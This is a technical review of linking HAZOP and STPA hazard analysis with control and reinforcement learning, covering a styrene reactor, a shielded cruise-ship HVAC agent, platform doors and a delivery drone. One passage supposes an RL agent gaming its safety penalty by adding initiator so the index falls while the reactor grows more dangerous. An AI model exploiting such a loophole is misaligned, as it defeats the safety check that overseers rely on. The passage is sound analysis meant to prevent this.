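The controller clearly helps, keeping the reactor 7 to 10 K cooler in the two runs that allow a comparison, but the results don't show whether the HAZOP constraint contributes. Marques and Alvarez compare a controller that has the constraint with no controller, and they report no run of the same controller without the constraint. The MPC layer's temperature zone already sets a ceiling of 326 K, so the layer would probably have resisted the heating without the constraint.

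There is some sign that the constraint had an effect. At the reference point, S is 200 + 100 + 25 = 325, which is over the threshold of 320, so the optimiser has to find a different operating point. A constraint that pushes the reactor towards cooler operation would explain why it was at 321.4 K, about 2 K below the reference, before the initiator failure. It would not explain why that temperature is below the lower limit of the MPC's own zone.

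The warm-coolant run is harder to reconcile with the formula. At steady state, the heat that the coolant carries away must equal the heat that enters the jacket. In the form used by Gutiérrez and colleagues, this balance has one unknown constant, and the reference values fix it at about 263 litres per hour:

Q_c(T_c − T_in) = 263(T − T_c)

Q_c is the coolant flow and T_in is the coolant's inlet temperature. With coolant entering at 301 K, the reactor at 323.5 K and the reported minimum flow of 288 litres per hour, the jacket settles at about 311.7 K. Even with the viscosity at the lowest value in its zone, S is then 324.6, and it would still be 320.8 at the maximum flow of 900 litres per hour. So either the simulation used values other than those in the paper, or the reactor was violating its safety constraint while its temperature looked normal.

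Two of the controller's responses also deserve a hazard team's attention. It cut the coolant flow when the coolant was too warm, and added more initiator solution when the feed had too much initiator. Neither response caused trouble in these runs, perhaps because the other flow compensated, but in an STPA, cutting the coolant flow when the coolant is too warm would be an obvious candidate for an unsafe control action.

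None of the runs came near a runaway, so they do not show that the constraint can prevent one. The model may also be unsuitable for that test because it ignores thermal initiation, in which hot styrene starts polymer chains without an initiator. Carvalho and Alvarez Toro (2023), in *Integração de controle avançado com a otimização em tempo real*, explain that the model leaves this out because it matters only above 373 K. A real runaway could exceed that temperature, and the model would then be missing a source of heat.

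A hotter operating point would also leave less margin for handling disturbances. Gutiérrez and colleagues ran their version of the reactor at 353.56 K and made the feed 5 K warmer. The coolant flow stayed at its maximum from 12 hours onwards, so the controller could not have increased cooling to counter a further disturbance.

### Neural networks for combinations of failures

All the deviations so far were single changes. HAZOP teams normally assume one failure at a time because the study would otherwise take too long. Yet according to *Toward HaZOP 4.0 approach for managing the complexities of the hazard* (2020), incident investigations show that almost all major accidents involved multiple failures or domino effects. The paper proposes using dynamic simulation to drop the assumption, and tries this on an industrial styrene process.

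The number of simulations grows quickly when failures are combined. With ten possible causes, each at five sizes, there are 50 single failures, 1,125 pairs and 15,000 triples.

The same six researchers, four of them at Shiraz University in Iran and one at TU Dresden, addressed this in *An artificial neural network approach to enrich HAZOP analysis of complex processes*. They simulated many combinations of causes at different sizes, calculated indexes of how bad each outcome was, ranked the scenarios by severity and sorted them into three levels. They then trained neural networks on the results as surrogate models, which predict the indexes and severity level faster than the simulator can calculate them.

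The accuracy of such a network depends on how well its training data covers the possible deviations. The propylene glycol reactor behaves quite differently on either side of certain flow rates, and a network trained on widely spaced deviations could miss such an abrupt change. A cautious team would use the network to find suspicious combinations of deviations and then simulate those properly.

*Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026) offers plant operators similar help through readable rules learned from simulated failures of an ethylene oxidation process. It uses simulation partly because data on real failures are scarce.

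### If a learned policy replaced the MPC

A trained policy could control the styrene reactor by replacing only the MPC layer. The hourly optimiser would still apply the safety constraint to the targets, and little protection would be lost because the present MPC layer does not check S either. The main loss would be the stability proof.

If the policy chose the flows on its own, nothing would enforce the constraint. The policy would compute an action from the latest measurements, without the optimiser's step of rejecting solutions that break a constraint in its model. The designer would have to add the constraint back as a penalty, a limit on average violations or a shield.

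According to the survey by Bloor and colleagues, process plants typically need constraints to hold during training as well as afterwards. Even a very large penalty may not ensure this. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025), an agent violated a 480 K limit at least once in each of two trials despite a penalty of 100,000.

The formula for S would also make a poor penalty. The HAZOP lists falling viscosity as a consequence of a dangerous deviation, but in the formula a lower viscosity reduces S. An agent could therefore lower its penalty by adding initiator. According to the linear model in the MPC layer, raising the initiator flow from 108 to 144 litres per hour would warm the reactor by about 1.4 K and lower the viscosity from 3.89 to about 3.22. S would fall from 325 to about 319.

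The reactor would now satisfy the safety constraint even though it would be hotter and contain more of the substance that the HAZOP warned about. The viscosity zone in the existing controller prevents this. An agent whose only safety signal was S would have no such limit, and trial and error tends to find such loopholes. A better index would count only changes in the dangerous direction.

The HAZOP deviations would carry over more easily than the formula. In the notation used earlier, a deviation is a value of the disturbance d. During training, the simulator could start each episode with a deviation of random type, size and duration, so that the agent learns to cope with warm feed or warm coolant. The designer would have to decide whether the agent can observe the deviation directly. If the real plant has no thermometer on the coolant inlet, the simulator should not give the agent that temperature.

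Some deviations should be reserved for testing, because a controller that handles the failures it trained on may not handle new ones. *RL-STPA* uses a similar loop, in which experiments reveal loss scenarios that targeted retraining then addresses.

The propylene glycol studies suggest a way to run such tests. Each deviation would be simulated twice, once with constant flows and once with the policy in control, and any case where the policy did worse would go back to the hazard team. This doesn't require understanding how the network works. The deviation sizes need to be chosen carefully, because random sampling could easily miss the narrow range where a modest drop in flow causes an oscillation. A map of the reactor's stable regions, which depends on the process and not on the controller, would show which sizes to test.

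## An STPA-derived shield for a simulated ship heating and ventilation system

The styrene reactor had a constraint from a HAZOP but no learned controller. In 2025, researchers at Aalto University in Finland used constraints from an STPA of a simulated cruise ship's heating, ventilation and air conditioning to build a shield for a learned controller. They also gave the constraints to a language model that wrote the controller's reward. The plant is a utility system, not a chemical process, but nothing in the method is specific to ships.

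*Exploring Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Shields Derived With System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (King, Shahinas and colleagues, 2025), a four-page conference paper, presents the shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning based Optimization of a Cruise Ship Energy Management System* (Shahinas, 2025), a master's thesis from the same project, gives the full design and most of the numbers.

### From the STPA to rules a program can check

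Heating and ventilation use about 40% of the energy that goes to a cruise ship's cabins, lighting and entertainment. Ventilating less and letting the cabins get too warm or too cold would easily save some of it, but regulations limit both. A cabin must stay between 22 and 25 °C and receive at least 20 litres of fresh air a second, or 8 litres per person.

The STPA covered a generic cruise-ship system and produced two kinds of constraint. Safety constraints restrict the state of the ship. For example, cabin temperature must not exceed 25 °C. Controller constraints restrict the command in a given context, such as requiring the controller to lower the temperature setting when a cabin is too warm. The corresponding unsafe control action would be not lowering the setting in that situation.

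Both kinds are easy to program as if-then checks. But Shahinas gives only examples of the constraints, without the full list or the unsafe control actions they came from, so readers of the thesis can't check the link between the STPA and the program. The fourth step of STPA, the loss scenarios, seems not to have influenced the experiments, since the thesis describes no runs with a jammed damper or a faulty thermometer.

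### The simulated ship and its faster copy

Shahinas simulated four cabins and the hallway between them in IDA ICE, a program for modelling buildings, and multiplied the energy use to represent a ship with 300 cabins. Two of the cabins hold two people each and the other two hold four each, and all occupants move around on a fixed schedule. The simulation uses Helsinki weather. Because IDA ICE models stationary buildings, the simulation leaves out the changes in climate and sun exposure that occur as a ship travels and turns. Separate models represent a 540 kWh battery and a diesel generator.

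IDA ICE is too slow for reinforcement learning. It accepts control settings only at the start of a run, so a controller that changes them every six minutes needs a new run for every step. One simulated day took four hours on a laptop. At that rate, each agent's 1,000 simulated days of training would have taken about five and a half months.

Shahinas therefore fitted a surrogate model to 143 IDA ICE runs, each covering a year in six-minute steps, and tried two designs. One predicted each step from the previous 50 (five hours). Because each prediction relied on earlier predictions, its errors built up and averaged 0.73 standard deviations, not much better than the error of about 1 from always guessing the mean. The other was a plain five-layer neural network that estimates the state of the cabins from the time of day, the weather and the control settings. Its error was 0.061, and Shahinas chose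 it.

### The agents, the shield and the language model

The agent observes 66 quantities, including the temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide level in each compartment, the power drawn by each part of the system, and the weather. It sets six things:

- the temperature of the air leaving the central air handling units
- the humidity of that air
- the cabin temperature below which heating starts
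- the cabin temperature above which cooling starts
- the airflow into the compartments
- the charging or discharging of the battery.

Shahinas compared three agents based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The ordinary PPO agent receives a single reward that combines energy use and violations. The other two use penalised PPO, which tracks violations separately, as in the constrained optimisation described earlier. One of these can set each command to any value within a range, while the other, like the ordinary agent, chooses among ten settings. Each agent trained for 1,000 one-day episodes, and Shahinas repeated the training with three random seeds.

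The shield works as follows.

1. The agent draws an action at random from its policy, which gives some actions a higher probability than others.
2. The shield feeds the action to the surrogate and gets a prediction of the next state.
3. It checks the prediction against the constraints. It can also repeat the prediction for several further steps.
4. If a constraint would fail, the shield rejects the action and draws another from the same policy. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

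Redrawing is simple, but it relies on the policy producing a safe action reasonably often. If 99% of the policy's probability is on unsafe actions, the shield needs 100 draws on average to find a safe one. Shahinas leaves finding the best look-ahead and redraw limit to future experiments and does not report the values used. This shield makes no worst-case calculation, unlike the shields with proofs.

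Shahinas also used the STPA constraints to design the reward, giving them to GPT-4 with a description of the ship model and the energy-saving goal, and asking for a reward function in Python. The code worked at the first attempt. Shahinas then trained an agent with it, reported the results to GPT-4 and asked for a better version, and later told it that violations were being counted and should fall. The third version was the final one.

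The handwritten alternative used energy consumption as the reward and the total distance of the sensor readings from their safe ranges as the cost. The score that Shahinas reports is instead a count of violations. One cabin that is 5 °C too warm adds the same cost as ten that are each 0.5 °C too warm, but it counts as one violation rather than ten. GPT-4 had been told that the count mattered, which may have given its version an advantage.

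### What the 87% compares

The table gives averages over 100 test days, with standard deviations for the violations. The agents' results come from the surrogate. "Open loop" means the settings are fixed regardless of conditions on the ship.

| Controller | Energy per day | Violations per day |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop | 7.0 MWh | 388.5 ± 151 |
| PPO | 3.6 MWh | 405.6 ± 121.5 |
| Penalised PPO, continuous settings | 7.8 MWh | 201.0 ± 194.9 |
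| Penalised PPO, ten settings | 6.7 MWh | 167.0 ± 139.8 |
| Same, with GPT-4's reward | 10.9 MWh | 72.1 ± 83.7 |
| Same, with the shield | 6.4 MWh | 64.4 ± 55.5 |
| Same, with both | 11.5 MWh | 48.9 ± 47.7 |

According to the thesis abstract, a shield and a generated reward cut violations by 87%. That figure compares 48.9 violations in the last row with 388.5 in the first, so it includes the effect of replacing fixed settings with a learned controller, which alone accounts for more than half of the fall. Compared with the same learned controller without the shield or GPT-4's reward, the fall is about 70%.

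The project aimed to save energy, but the safest controller used 64% more than the fixed settings. Shahinas prefers the shielded agent with the handwritten reward, and the table supports that choice. Adding GPT-4's reward to the shielded agent removed about 15 more violations a day but increased energy use by 5.1 MWh. The shielded agent's slightly lower energy use may be due to chance, since Shahinas trained the agents in the two rows separately.

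The ordinary PPO agent shows the weakness of a single reward. It almost halved energy use, but its safety violations rose during training because Shahinas had weighted the handwritten reward towards energy.

The open-loop baseline averaged 388.5 violations in a day of 240 steps, or about 1.6 per step, even though Shahinas chose its settings to be comfortably inside the safe range. The count must include several constraints, and some of them were probably stricter than the regulations, or else the cabins did not reach the set temperatures. Shahinas warns that the absolute number depends on how the constraints were set up and that only comparisons matter. But a percentage reduction also depends on the baseline, and a conventional feedback controller, which Shahinas suggests for future work, might have had far fewer violations.

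According to the method description, the open-loop settings went into the IDA ICE simulation, whereas the agents ran on the surrogate. If the numbers in the table were produced this way, the 87% compares two controllers that ran on different models.

### What happened in the slower simulation

Shahinas also ran the penalised PPO agent with GPT-4's reward directly in IDA ICE, for one day with the shield and one day without. The thesis calls IDA ICE the white-box model because it calculates the physics explicitly.

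Violations fell about 14%, from 77 without the shield to 66 with it. Energy use was nearly the same, at 5.6 and 5.5 MWh. For the same agent on the surrogate, the shield had reduced violations by about 32%, from 72.1 to 48.9.

So the shield may have lost more than half of its effect when the physics became more realistic, or it may have had no effect at all in that run. One day per setting is too little data to tell which. The agent chooses its actions partly at random, and on the surrogate its violations varied from day to day with a standard deviation of 83.7, so a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The run does show that an agent trained on the surrogate doesn't immediately fail in IDA ICE.

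### A shield tested on its own model

In the main experiments, the surrogate was both the simulated ship that the agent controlled and the model that the shield used to predict what the ship would do. Shahinas points out that the shield therefore has full information about the state the agent will reach. Its predictions cannot be wrong, because the same model produces both the prediction and the outcome.

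Testing of this kind can find programming errors and show whether the agent has enough safe actions to choose from. If the shield could predict every violation but still allowed the remaining 64.4 a day, it presumably found no safe action at those steps, either because none existed or because it stopped redrawing too soon. The thesis does not distinguish between these causes, although the first would be a problem with the ship or the constraints, while the second could be fixed just by allowing more computing time.

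The test cannot show how well the shield works when its surrogate model is wrong, which is the main thing to know before installing it. A controller that saves energy tends to run close to the limits, where small errors matter most. If the surrogate predicts 24.9 °C for a cabin and is 0.2 °C too low, the shield allows the action and the cabin reaches 25.1 °C, above the 25 °C limit.

The error of 0.061 standard deviations may also be too low an estimate for this use. In the IDA ICE runs used to train the surrogate, the settings either stayed the same all year or followed a daily schedule, and Shahinas measured the error on runs of the same kind. A learned controller can change all six settings every six minutes, and the training runs included nothing like that.

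The simplest remedy is a safety margin. If the surrogate's temperature error never exceeds 0.3 °C, the shield can enforce a limit of 24.7 °C. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) states that a shield can guarantee safety only if its model allows for all relevant uncertainty, including uncertainty about the model itself. The model can be much simpler than the plant as long as the plant's behaviour always falls within the range the model predicts. A surrogate that gives only a single best guess does not meet this condition.

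*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to get such a range from data. A shield based on single estimates of a system's behaviour can lose its guarantee through statistical error, so the method learns a set of plausible models and permits only behaviour that is safe under all of them. The shield is restrictive at first and becomes less so as data accumulate, and its guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence. For the ship, a rough equivalent would be to fit several surrogates and reject any action that at least one of them predicts to be unsafe.

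### A surrogate with almost no memory

The second weakness is in the surrogate itself. Shahinas lists its inputs as the time of day, the weather and the control settings, but not the cabin's earlier temperature, which matters because real rooms warm and cool slowly.

An invented example shows how this affects the shield. A cabin has reached 27 °C after an afternoon of sun, and the controller requests 23 °C. Suppose that in a real cabin the gap between the actual and requested temperatures halves every 80 minutes. The cabin would then be at 26.8 °C after six minutes and 25 °C after 80 minutes. The surrogate has no record of the hot afternoon, so it predicts something near 23 °C at the next step. The shield therefore detects no violation and approves the action, and the cabin stays over the limit for more than an hour.

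The controller should have started cooling before the sun came round, but an agent cannot learn this from the surrogate, because early cooling there uses energy and brings no later benefit. Shahinas writes more generally that the agent may wrongly learn that its actions hardly affect the future, and concentrate on short-term gains.

The missing memory also makes it less useful for the shield to look several steps ahead. If each predicted state depends on the settings at that step and hardly at all on the previous state, a ten-step forecast is little more than ten separate one-step forecasts.

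The result in a cabin is an uncomfortable passenger, but it would be much worse in the stirred tank of the worked example, because a surrogate that does not track accumulated heat and unreacted material could not distinguish a recoverable state from an irrecoverable one. Applying the Aalto method to a reactor would require something like the design Shahinas rejected, with smaller errors.

### Why blocking actions during training can hinder learning

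King and colleagues used the shield both to train the agent and to block unsafe behaviour in operation. They report preliminary findings that blocking during training made it harder for the agent to learn a safe policy, while blocking during testing significantly reduced violations. In the training experiment Shahinas describes, which used three seeds per agent, the agent with the shield did much worse than an otherwise identical agent without it.

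Shahinas suggests that the shield limited the agent's exploration, especially of unsafe states that would have given it strong negative feedback.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses shields that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose the highest safe setting for a cabin is 25 °C. Proposals of 26 °C and 30 °C both become 25 °C and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from the reward that 26 °C was closer to safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Learning algorithms commonly include a critic, a network that estimates how much reward an action will lead to. With aliasing, the critic's estimate becomes flat across the unsafe region, so the policy has no slope to follow back to safety. In an example with a small simulated aircraft, the policy never reached the safe region, and its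 actions were suboptimal even after the shield corrected them.

Their analysis does not cover the Aalto case directly, because it leaves out PPO and the Aalto shield redraws actions instead of moving them to the nearest safe one. But a short calculation suggests that redrawing has a similar effect. Suppose a command has ten settings, the policy picks each with a probability of 10%, and three are unsafe. Let m be the average return from the seven safe settings.

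- If the agent proposes an unsafe setting, the shield replaces it with a random safe one, so the proposal earns m on average.
- The average over all ten settings is 0.7m + 0.3m = m.

PPO adjusts the policy according to how much better or worse than average an action turned out. For an unsafe proposal, this difference is m − m = 0, so the agent learns which safe settings are best but gets no signal that the unsafe ones are bad. Without the shield, the three unsafe settings would have led to violations, and the agent would have learned to avoid them.

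This assumes that the algorithm records the action the agent proposed. If it recorded the action the shield carried out instead, the unsafe settings would not appear in the data. Krasowski and colleagues also point out that PPO is an on-policy algorithm, meaning that it is designed to learn from actions drawn from its current policy, and a shield changes which actions appear and how often. Shahinas does not say which action the Aalto agents recorded.

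### Evidence that shields can help training

Shahinas presents the result as agreeing with *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and cites that paper for the advice to use a shield only in operation. But the 2022 paper concludes that shielding improved the agents' performance during learning. It adds that the shield must stay on afterwards, whether or not the agent trained with one.

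Other work also finds benefits, or at least no harm. In *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023), Vaaler, Husa and colleagues trained an agent to steer a simulated ship with a predictive safety filter, and the filter did not slow its learning. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents in a small grid world had to avoid slipping into lava. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training with few violations, while the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

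The grid-world shield is a pre-shield, which limits the agent's choices to permitted actions, so it doesn't have to replace an action afterwards. This avoids aliasing, which probably explains part of the difference from the Aalto result.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained with an ideal filter, one that blocks every unsafe action and nothing else, eventually performs as well as the safety constraints allow. The Aalto shield was not ideal, since it let through dozens of violations a day, and a proof about eventual performance is little guide to the first 1,000 episodes. The proof is therefore compatible with the Aalto finding, which is better read as a result about one shield and one algorithm than as a general rule.

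### Known remedies

The most common remedy is to charge the agent for each intervention. Markgraf and colleagues subtract

h = w(u − u_safe)²

from the reward, where u is the proposed action, u_safe is the replacement and w is a weight. With the 25 °C limit, a proposal of 26 °C now costs w and one of 30 °C costs 25w, so the agent can tell which is closer to safe. For a shield that redraws, a fixed charge h whenever it rejects a proposal would be enough. In the ten-setting example, an unsafe proposal then earns m − h against an average of m − 0.3h. It comes out 0.7h below average, and the agent learns to avoid it.

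Krasowski and colleagues found that such a penalty improved training on their two test problems, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small aircraft. Markgraf and colleagues had mixed results. With A2C, the more similar of their two algorithms to PPO, the penalty helped a lot in two balancing tasks and made a navigation task slightly worse. It helped slightly in an energy task that trades indoor temperature against electricity cost, which is the most similar of the four tasks to the Aalto ship simulation. A large penalty weight badly hurt performance on the pendulum in some runs, so the weight needs to be chosen carefully.

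Another remedy, mentioned earlier for post-shields, is to credit the reward to the action carried out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives similar advice. Krasowski and colleagues consider this a better fit for off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that their current policy did not choose. For PPO, they favour recording the proposed action, which can be combined with the penalty.

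Listing the permitted actions, as in the grid world, would be hard for the ship. Six commands with ten settings each make a million combinations, and a cooling setting may be safe at one airflow but not at another. Checking every combination at each of the 240,000 training steps would take 240 billion calls to the surrogate.

The Aalto researchers' solution was to train without the shield and switch it on afterwards. This is reasonable in a simulation, where an overheated cabin harms nobody. It would not suit an agent that continues to learn on a real ship or plant, where the shield has to stay on and may have to change as the agent gathers data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a shield that changes in this way. This creates a dilemma, because the agent sometimes has to try a blocked action to find out whether it is safe.

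## Unsafe control actions used as training signals: platform doors and a landing drone

The Aalto shield used STPA constraints to check an agent's actions from outside. Two other methods, neither tried on a chemical process, use unsafe control actions in training. Chang, Kwon and Kwon (2024), in *STPA-RL*, train an agent on a model of railway platform doors and collect its mistakes as loss scenarios. *RL-STPA*, by Steven Senczyszyn and colleagues at Michigan Technological University, the company ARiA and the US Army, starts with an agent already trained to fly a delivery drone, looks for its unsafe control actions and retrains it. The agent is therefore a tool for the analysis in *STPA-RL*, whereas *RL-STPA* analyses the agent itself.

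### From an STPA to a decision process

Chang, Kwon and Kwon build the agent's states, actions, rewards and transitions from the first three steps of an STPA, which analysts still do by hand. The agent then does the fourth step, searching for loss scenarios.

| In the STPA | In the decision process |
|---|---|
| Process model (what the controller knows about the plant) | State |
| Control action | Action |
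| Control algorithm | Policy |
| Changes in the plant and its surroundings | Probabilities of moving from one state to another |
| Unsafe control action | Negative reward, and the episode ends |
| Loss scenario | Recorded path that ends in a hazard |

Ending the episode after an unsafe action penalizes the door agent because it loses all future rewards. The agent earns 1 for every safe action, so with a discount factor of 0.99, an endless run of safe actions is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Ending the episode is a penalty only because the rewards are positive, unlike those in much of process control.

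Turning the process model into the state is more questionable. Many loss scenarios arise because the process model is wrong, but the door agent sees the true state at every step, so the sensor can never miss a suitcase in the doorway. Chang, Kwon and Kwon cite earlier work on human-robot collaboration that uses a partially observable decision process, where the agent gets only imperfect readings. A process of that kind could include such scenarios.

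### The platform doors

Platform screen doors separate waiting passengers from the track. The model has four door positions (closed, opening, open, closing), three train states (stopped, ready to depart, moving) and an obstacle sensor that either detects something or doesn't. That makes 24 states and, with two commands (open and close), 48 state–action pairs.

The reward follows the rule that the doors should open if the train has stopped or the sensor detects an obstacle, and close otherwise. This rule also determines the last column of the table. Exactly one command is safe in each state, so half of the 48 state-command pairs count as hazardous before any training starts.

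| Hazard | When it occurs in the model | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| H01: door opens while the train is running | "Open", train moving, no obstacle | 4 |
| H02: door closes on a person or object | "Close", obstacle present | 12 |
| H03: door does not open after the train stops | "Close", train stopped, no obstacle | 4 |
| H04: door does not close before departure | "Open", train ready, no obstacle | 4 |

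The reward rule contradicts the first safety constraint in the STPA it came from. The constraint requires the door to be closed whenever the train is moving, but the rule rewards the agent for opening the door of a moving train if the sensor detects an obstacle. In one published loss scenario, the train is moving with the door fully closed when an obstacle appears, and the agent opens the door, which counts as a safe step. The loss comes at the next step, when the obstacle has gone and the agent keeps opening the door, but a hazard team would have objected to the first opening.

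Chang, Kwon and Kwon trained the agent with A2C for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, then ran 1,000 more episodes and recorded every path that ended in a hazard. They define a loss scenario as the last safe step plus the unsafe one. They obtained 38 loss scenarios from 4 hazards and 11 unsafe control actions.

H04 was the most common hazard, at 38% of the total, although it accounts for only a sixth of the hazardous pairs. In a typical path, the door finishes opening at a stopped train, the train becomes ready to depart, and the agent keeps giving the "open" command. A mistake is plausible here because the correct command has just changed from "open" to "close". One such path, in which an obstacle also disappears at that moment, made up 11% of the total.

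Chang, Kwon and Kwon want these frequencies to guide design decisions where accident statistics are lacking. But the frequency of a hazard here depends on how often the agent reaches a state and how often it errs there, so the 38% describes the agent rather than the doors. An ordinary door controller runs fixed logic and would not make the same errors. It would open the doors at the wrong moment because of a broken sensor or a late signal from the train, and the model includes neither. The scenarios have a similar weakness, because the fourth step of STPA is to explain why a controller would give an unsafe command, and here the immediate explanation is always that the agent picked the wrong command.

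This model is small enough that learning isn't necessary. A safe command fixes the next door position, which leaves at most six combinations of train and obstacle, and in each, one command is hazardous. There are therefore at most 24 × 6 = 144 two-step scenarios, and a short program could list them all. Learning might be useful on a system too large to enumerate, but Chang, Kwon and Kwon leave larger systems to future work. They acknowledge that the results are only as accurate as the STPA and the control algorithm behind the model.

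### Searching for failures with an agent that avoids them

The trained door agent earned an average reward of about 200 per episode, which suggests about one unsafe action every 200 steps. If better training cut this to one every 100,000 steps, the 1,000 test episodes would produce about 10 hazards instead of nearly 1,000. A perfect agent would produce none, so the list of loss scenarios would shrink even though the doors were no safer.

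The method finds hazards only because the agent still makes mistakes. Chang, Kwon and Kwon attribute the modest average reward to deliberate randomness, since the agent draws each command from its policy's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. How much randomness remains is uncertain. They also report that "open" led to a hazard with a frequency of 52% when the door was open, the train was ready and there was no obstacle. If this means that the agent chose "open" about half the time in that state, it is hard to reconcile with 200 safe steps per episode, unless trains rarely depart.

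Testers of learned agents have met a similar problem. Many testing methods look for low rewards, but Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a well-trained agent earns high rewards nearly everywhere. When an agent balances a pole on a cart, every successful run earns exactly the same reward, so the rewards don't show which runs came close to failing. Their method starts with the tasks that look hardest, such as those that begin far from the stable state, and spreads the remaining tests evenly. It reduced testing effort by more than half compared with random tests. A HAZOP could identify which tasks are likely to be hardest for a reactor's controller. Spreading the other tests evenly also matters because agents sometimes pass a hard test and fail an easier one, much as the propylene glycol reactor coped with large feed increases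 but not with a 17% drop.

The training log is another possible source, since an agent makes many of its mistakes early in training. The door study uses the agent only to explore, so an early mistake would be as useful there as a late one. Early mistakes would be less useful for judging a finished controller. *DreamTest* (2026), a method for testing learned agents, re-runs logged failures with the final agent because the agent may have since learned to handle them.

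A more direct approach is to reward an agent for causing failures. In adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied to prototypes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the system under test stays fixed and a second agent controls the disturbances around it. Its reward is

- log p(x | s) at each step, where p is the probability of the disturbance x in state s
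- a bonus R_E if the run ends in a failure
- −d if it ends without one, where d measures how far the run was from failing.

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the agent looks for the most likely route to a failure. Suppose a stirred tank overheats either after one cooling fault with a probability of 0.01 or after two independent faults with a probability of 0.001 each. Both routes earn the bonus, but the first adds −4.6 and the second −13.8, so the agent prefers the single fault. The natural choice for d would be the gap between the highest temperature reached and the limit. The agent could then learn that a run peaking at 385 K came closer to overheating than one peaking at 360 K.

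This design also suits reactors because it works with continuous states and with simulators that hide their internal state. When the state is hidden, the agent can choose the seeds of the random-number generator and replay them to return to an earlier point. Lee and colleagues needed this because they received the collision-avoidance system as a compiled program. Another version runs two systems side by side and looks for disturbances that make one fail but not the other. On a reactor, it could automate the comparison that Danko and colleagues made between a constant coolant flow and an active controller.

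Adaptive stress testing needs probabilities for the disturbances, which a HAZOP does not provide. It also concentrates on the most likely failure, whereas an STPA needs a broad set of scenarios. Analysts would therefore have to exclude each path to failure they had found and search again. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) is closer to STPA's purpose. It searches a driving simulator for conditions that violate the assumptions behind a safety analysis, and treats each violation as a loss scenario. The method is so far a proof of concept on a car's door locks.

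An agent rewarded for safe actions is therefore a poor tool for exploring the hazards of a plant that a different controller will run. But if the agent itself will run the plant, analysts need to know about the mistakes it still makes.

### Splitting up a task the agent learned whole

*RL-STPA* deals with that second situation. Its main change to STPA is to the control structure. An ordinary drone has separate parts for navigation, stability and obstacle avoidance, so an analyst can draw them and examine the commands that pass between them. A learned policy maps sensor readings directly to actions, so it has no such parts to draw.

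Senczyszyn and colleagues divide the task instead of the controller. They look for phases that follow each other in time, for groups of states in which the network shows similar activity, and for divisions that make sense to an expert. The agent still learns the whole task at once, but the testers examine it one subtask at a time, each with its own scoring. The drone carries parcels through a forest, and its subtasks are

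- take-off and flight between points
- obstacle avoidance
- descent and landing.

For each subtask, the analysts go through the four types of unsafe control action. They treat a whole behaviour, obstacle avoidance, as the control action, rather than a command to a motor. In their entries, the agent fails to avoid an obstacle, swerves when there is none, reacts too late, or reacts with too little force. A program can't check "fails to avoid" until somebody defines it using distances and speeds. Unsafe actions would be easier to define for a reactor, because its agent issues commands that an engineer can name, such as a coolant flow.

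### Perturbation tests

The testers disturb the simulation over set ranges to find out when the unsafe actions occur. Sensors get random noise, lose up to half their field of view or lag by up to five frames. The drone's response can be noisy or late. The testers also vary the surroundings, using wind of up to 40 miles an hour, fog and moving obstacles. The method is "coverage-guided" in that it lays a grid over these ranges and samples more heavily in critical regions.

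A full grid with five levels for each of seven quantities (three for the sensors, two for the response, plus wind and fog) would have 78,125 combinations. At 20 flights each, it would require about 1.6 million flights per subtask. Senczyszyn and colleagues list the amount of computation required among the method's limits and suggest replacing the grid with a search that concentrates on high-risk regions.

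Research on fuzzing, the automatic generation of large numbers of test inputs, offers some guidance, although "coverage" there usually means favouring tests that reach new states. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) found that MDPFuzz, a well-known fuzzing tool, does detect faults, but advises against using its coverage model. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), Kang, You and colleagues found an updated version of MDPFuzz the best of six methods at finding crashes, and link its success to running many tests quickly. Random testing worked well on simple tasks, but guided search mattered more on complex ones. Random tests would therefore be a sensible baseline for any reactor study.

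### The drone in the wind

The simulated drone is based on the Crazyflie 2.0, a very small quadcopter. It must fly no faster than 15 m/s, stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles and deliver its parcel within 0.5 m of the target. The agent trained for 20 million steps with PPO. Senczyszyn and colleagues report results only for obstacle avoidance, in which the drone starts on one side of a tree and must reach a point on the other. Each condition appears to have had 20 flights.

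| Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With no wind and three trees instead of one, the success rate was 90%. Based on the flight paths, the researchers attribute most failures to avoidance that was too weak around the three trees and either too weak or too strong in the 9 m/s wind.

They conclude that the agent is safe to deploy if obstacles do not vary in size and the wind stays at or below 4.5 m/s. That is generous, since one flight in 20 failed at 4.5 m/s. Even 20 successes in 20 flights are weak evidence, because an agent that fails 14% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding in all 20.

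The success rate also doesn't capture hazard H-1 on the researchers' own list, which is coming too close. Even with no wind, in the condition with 100% success, the drone came closer than 0.25 m to the tree. Keeping that distance is the first safety constraint, so by the standards of the STPA the baseline agent was already unsafe, although it hit nothing. In the slides *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, presented in September 2025, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues state instead that the agent kept the minimum distance in the baseline.

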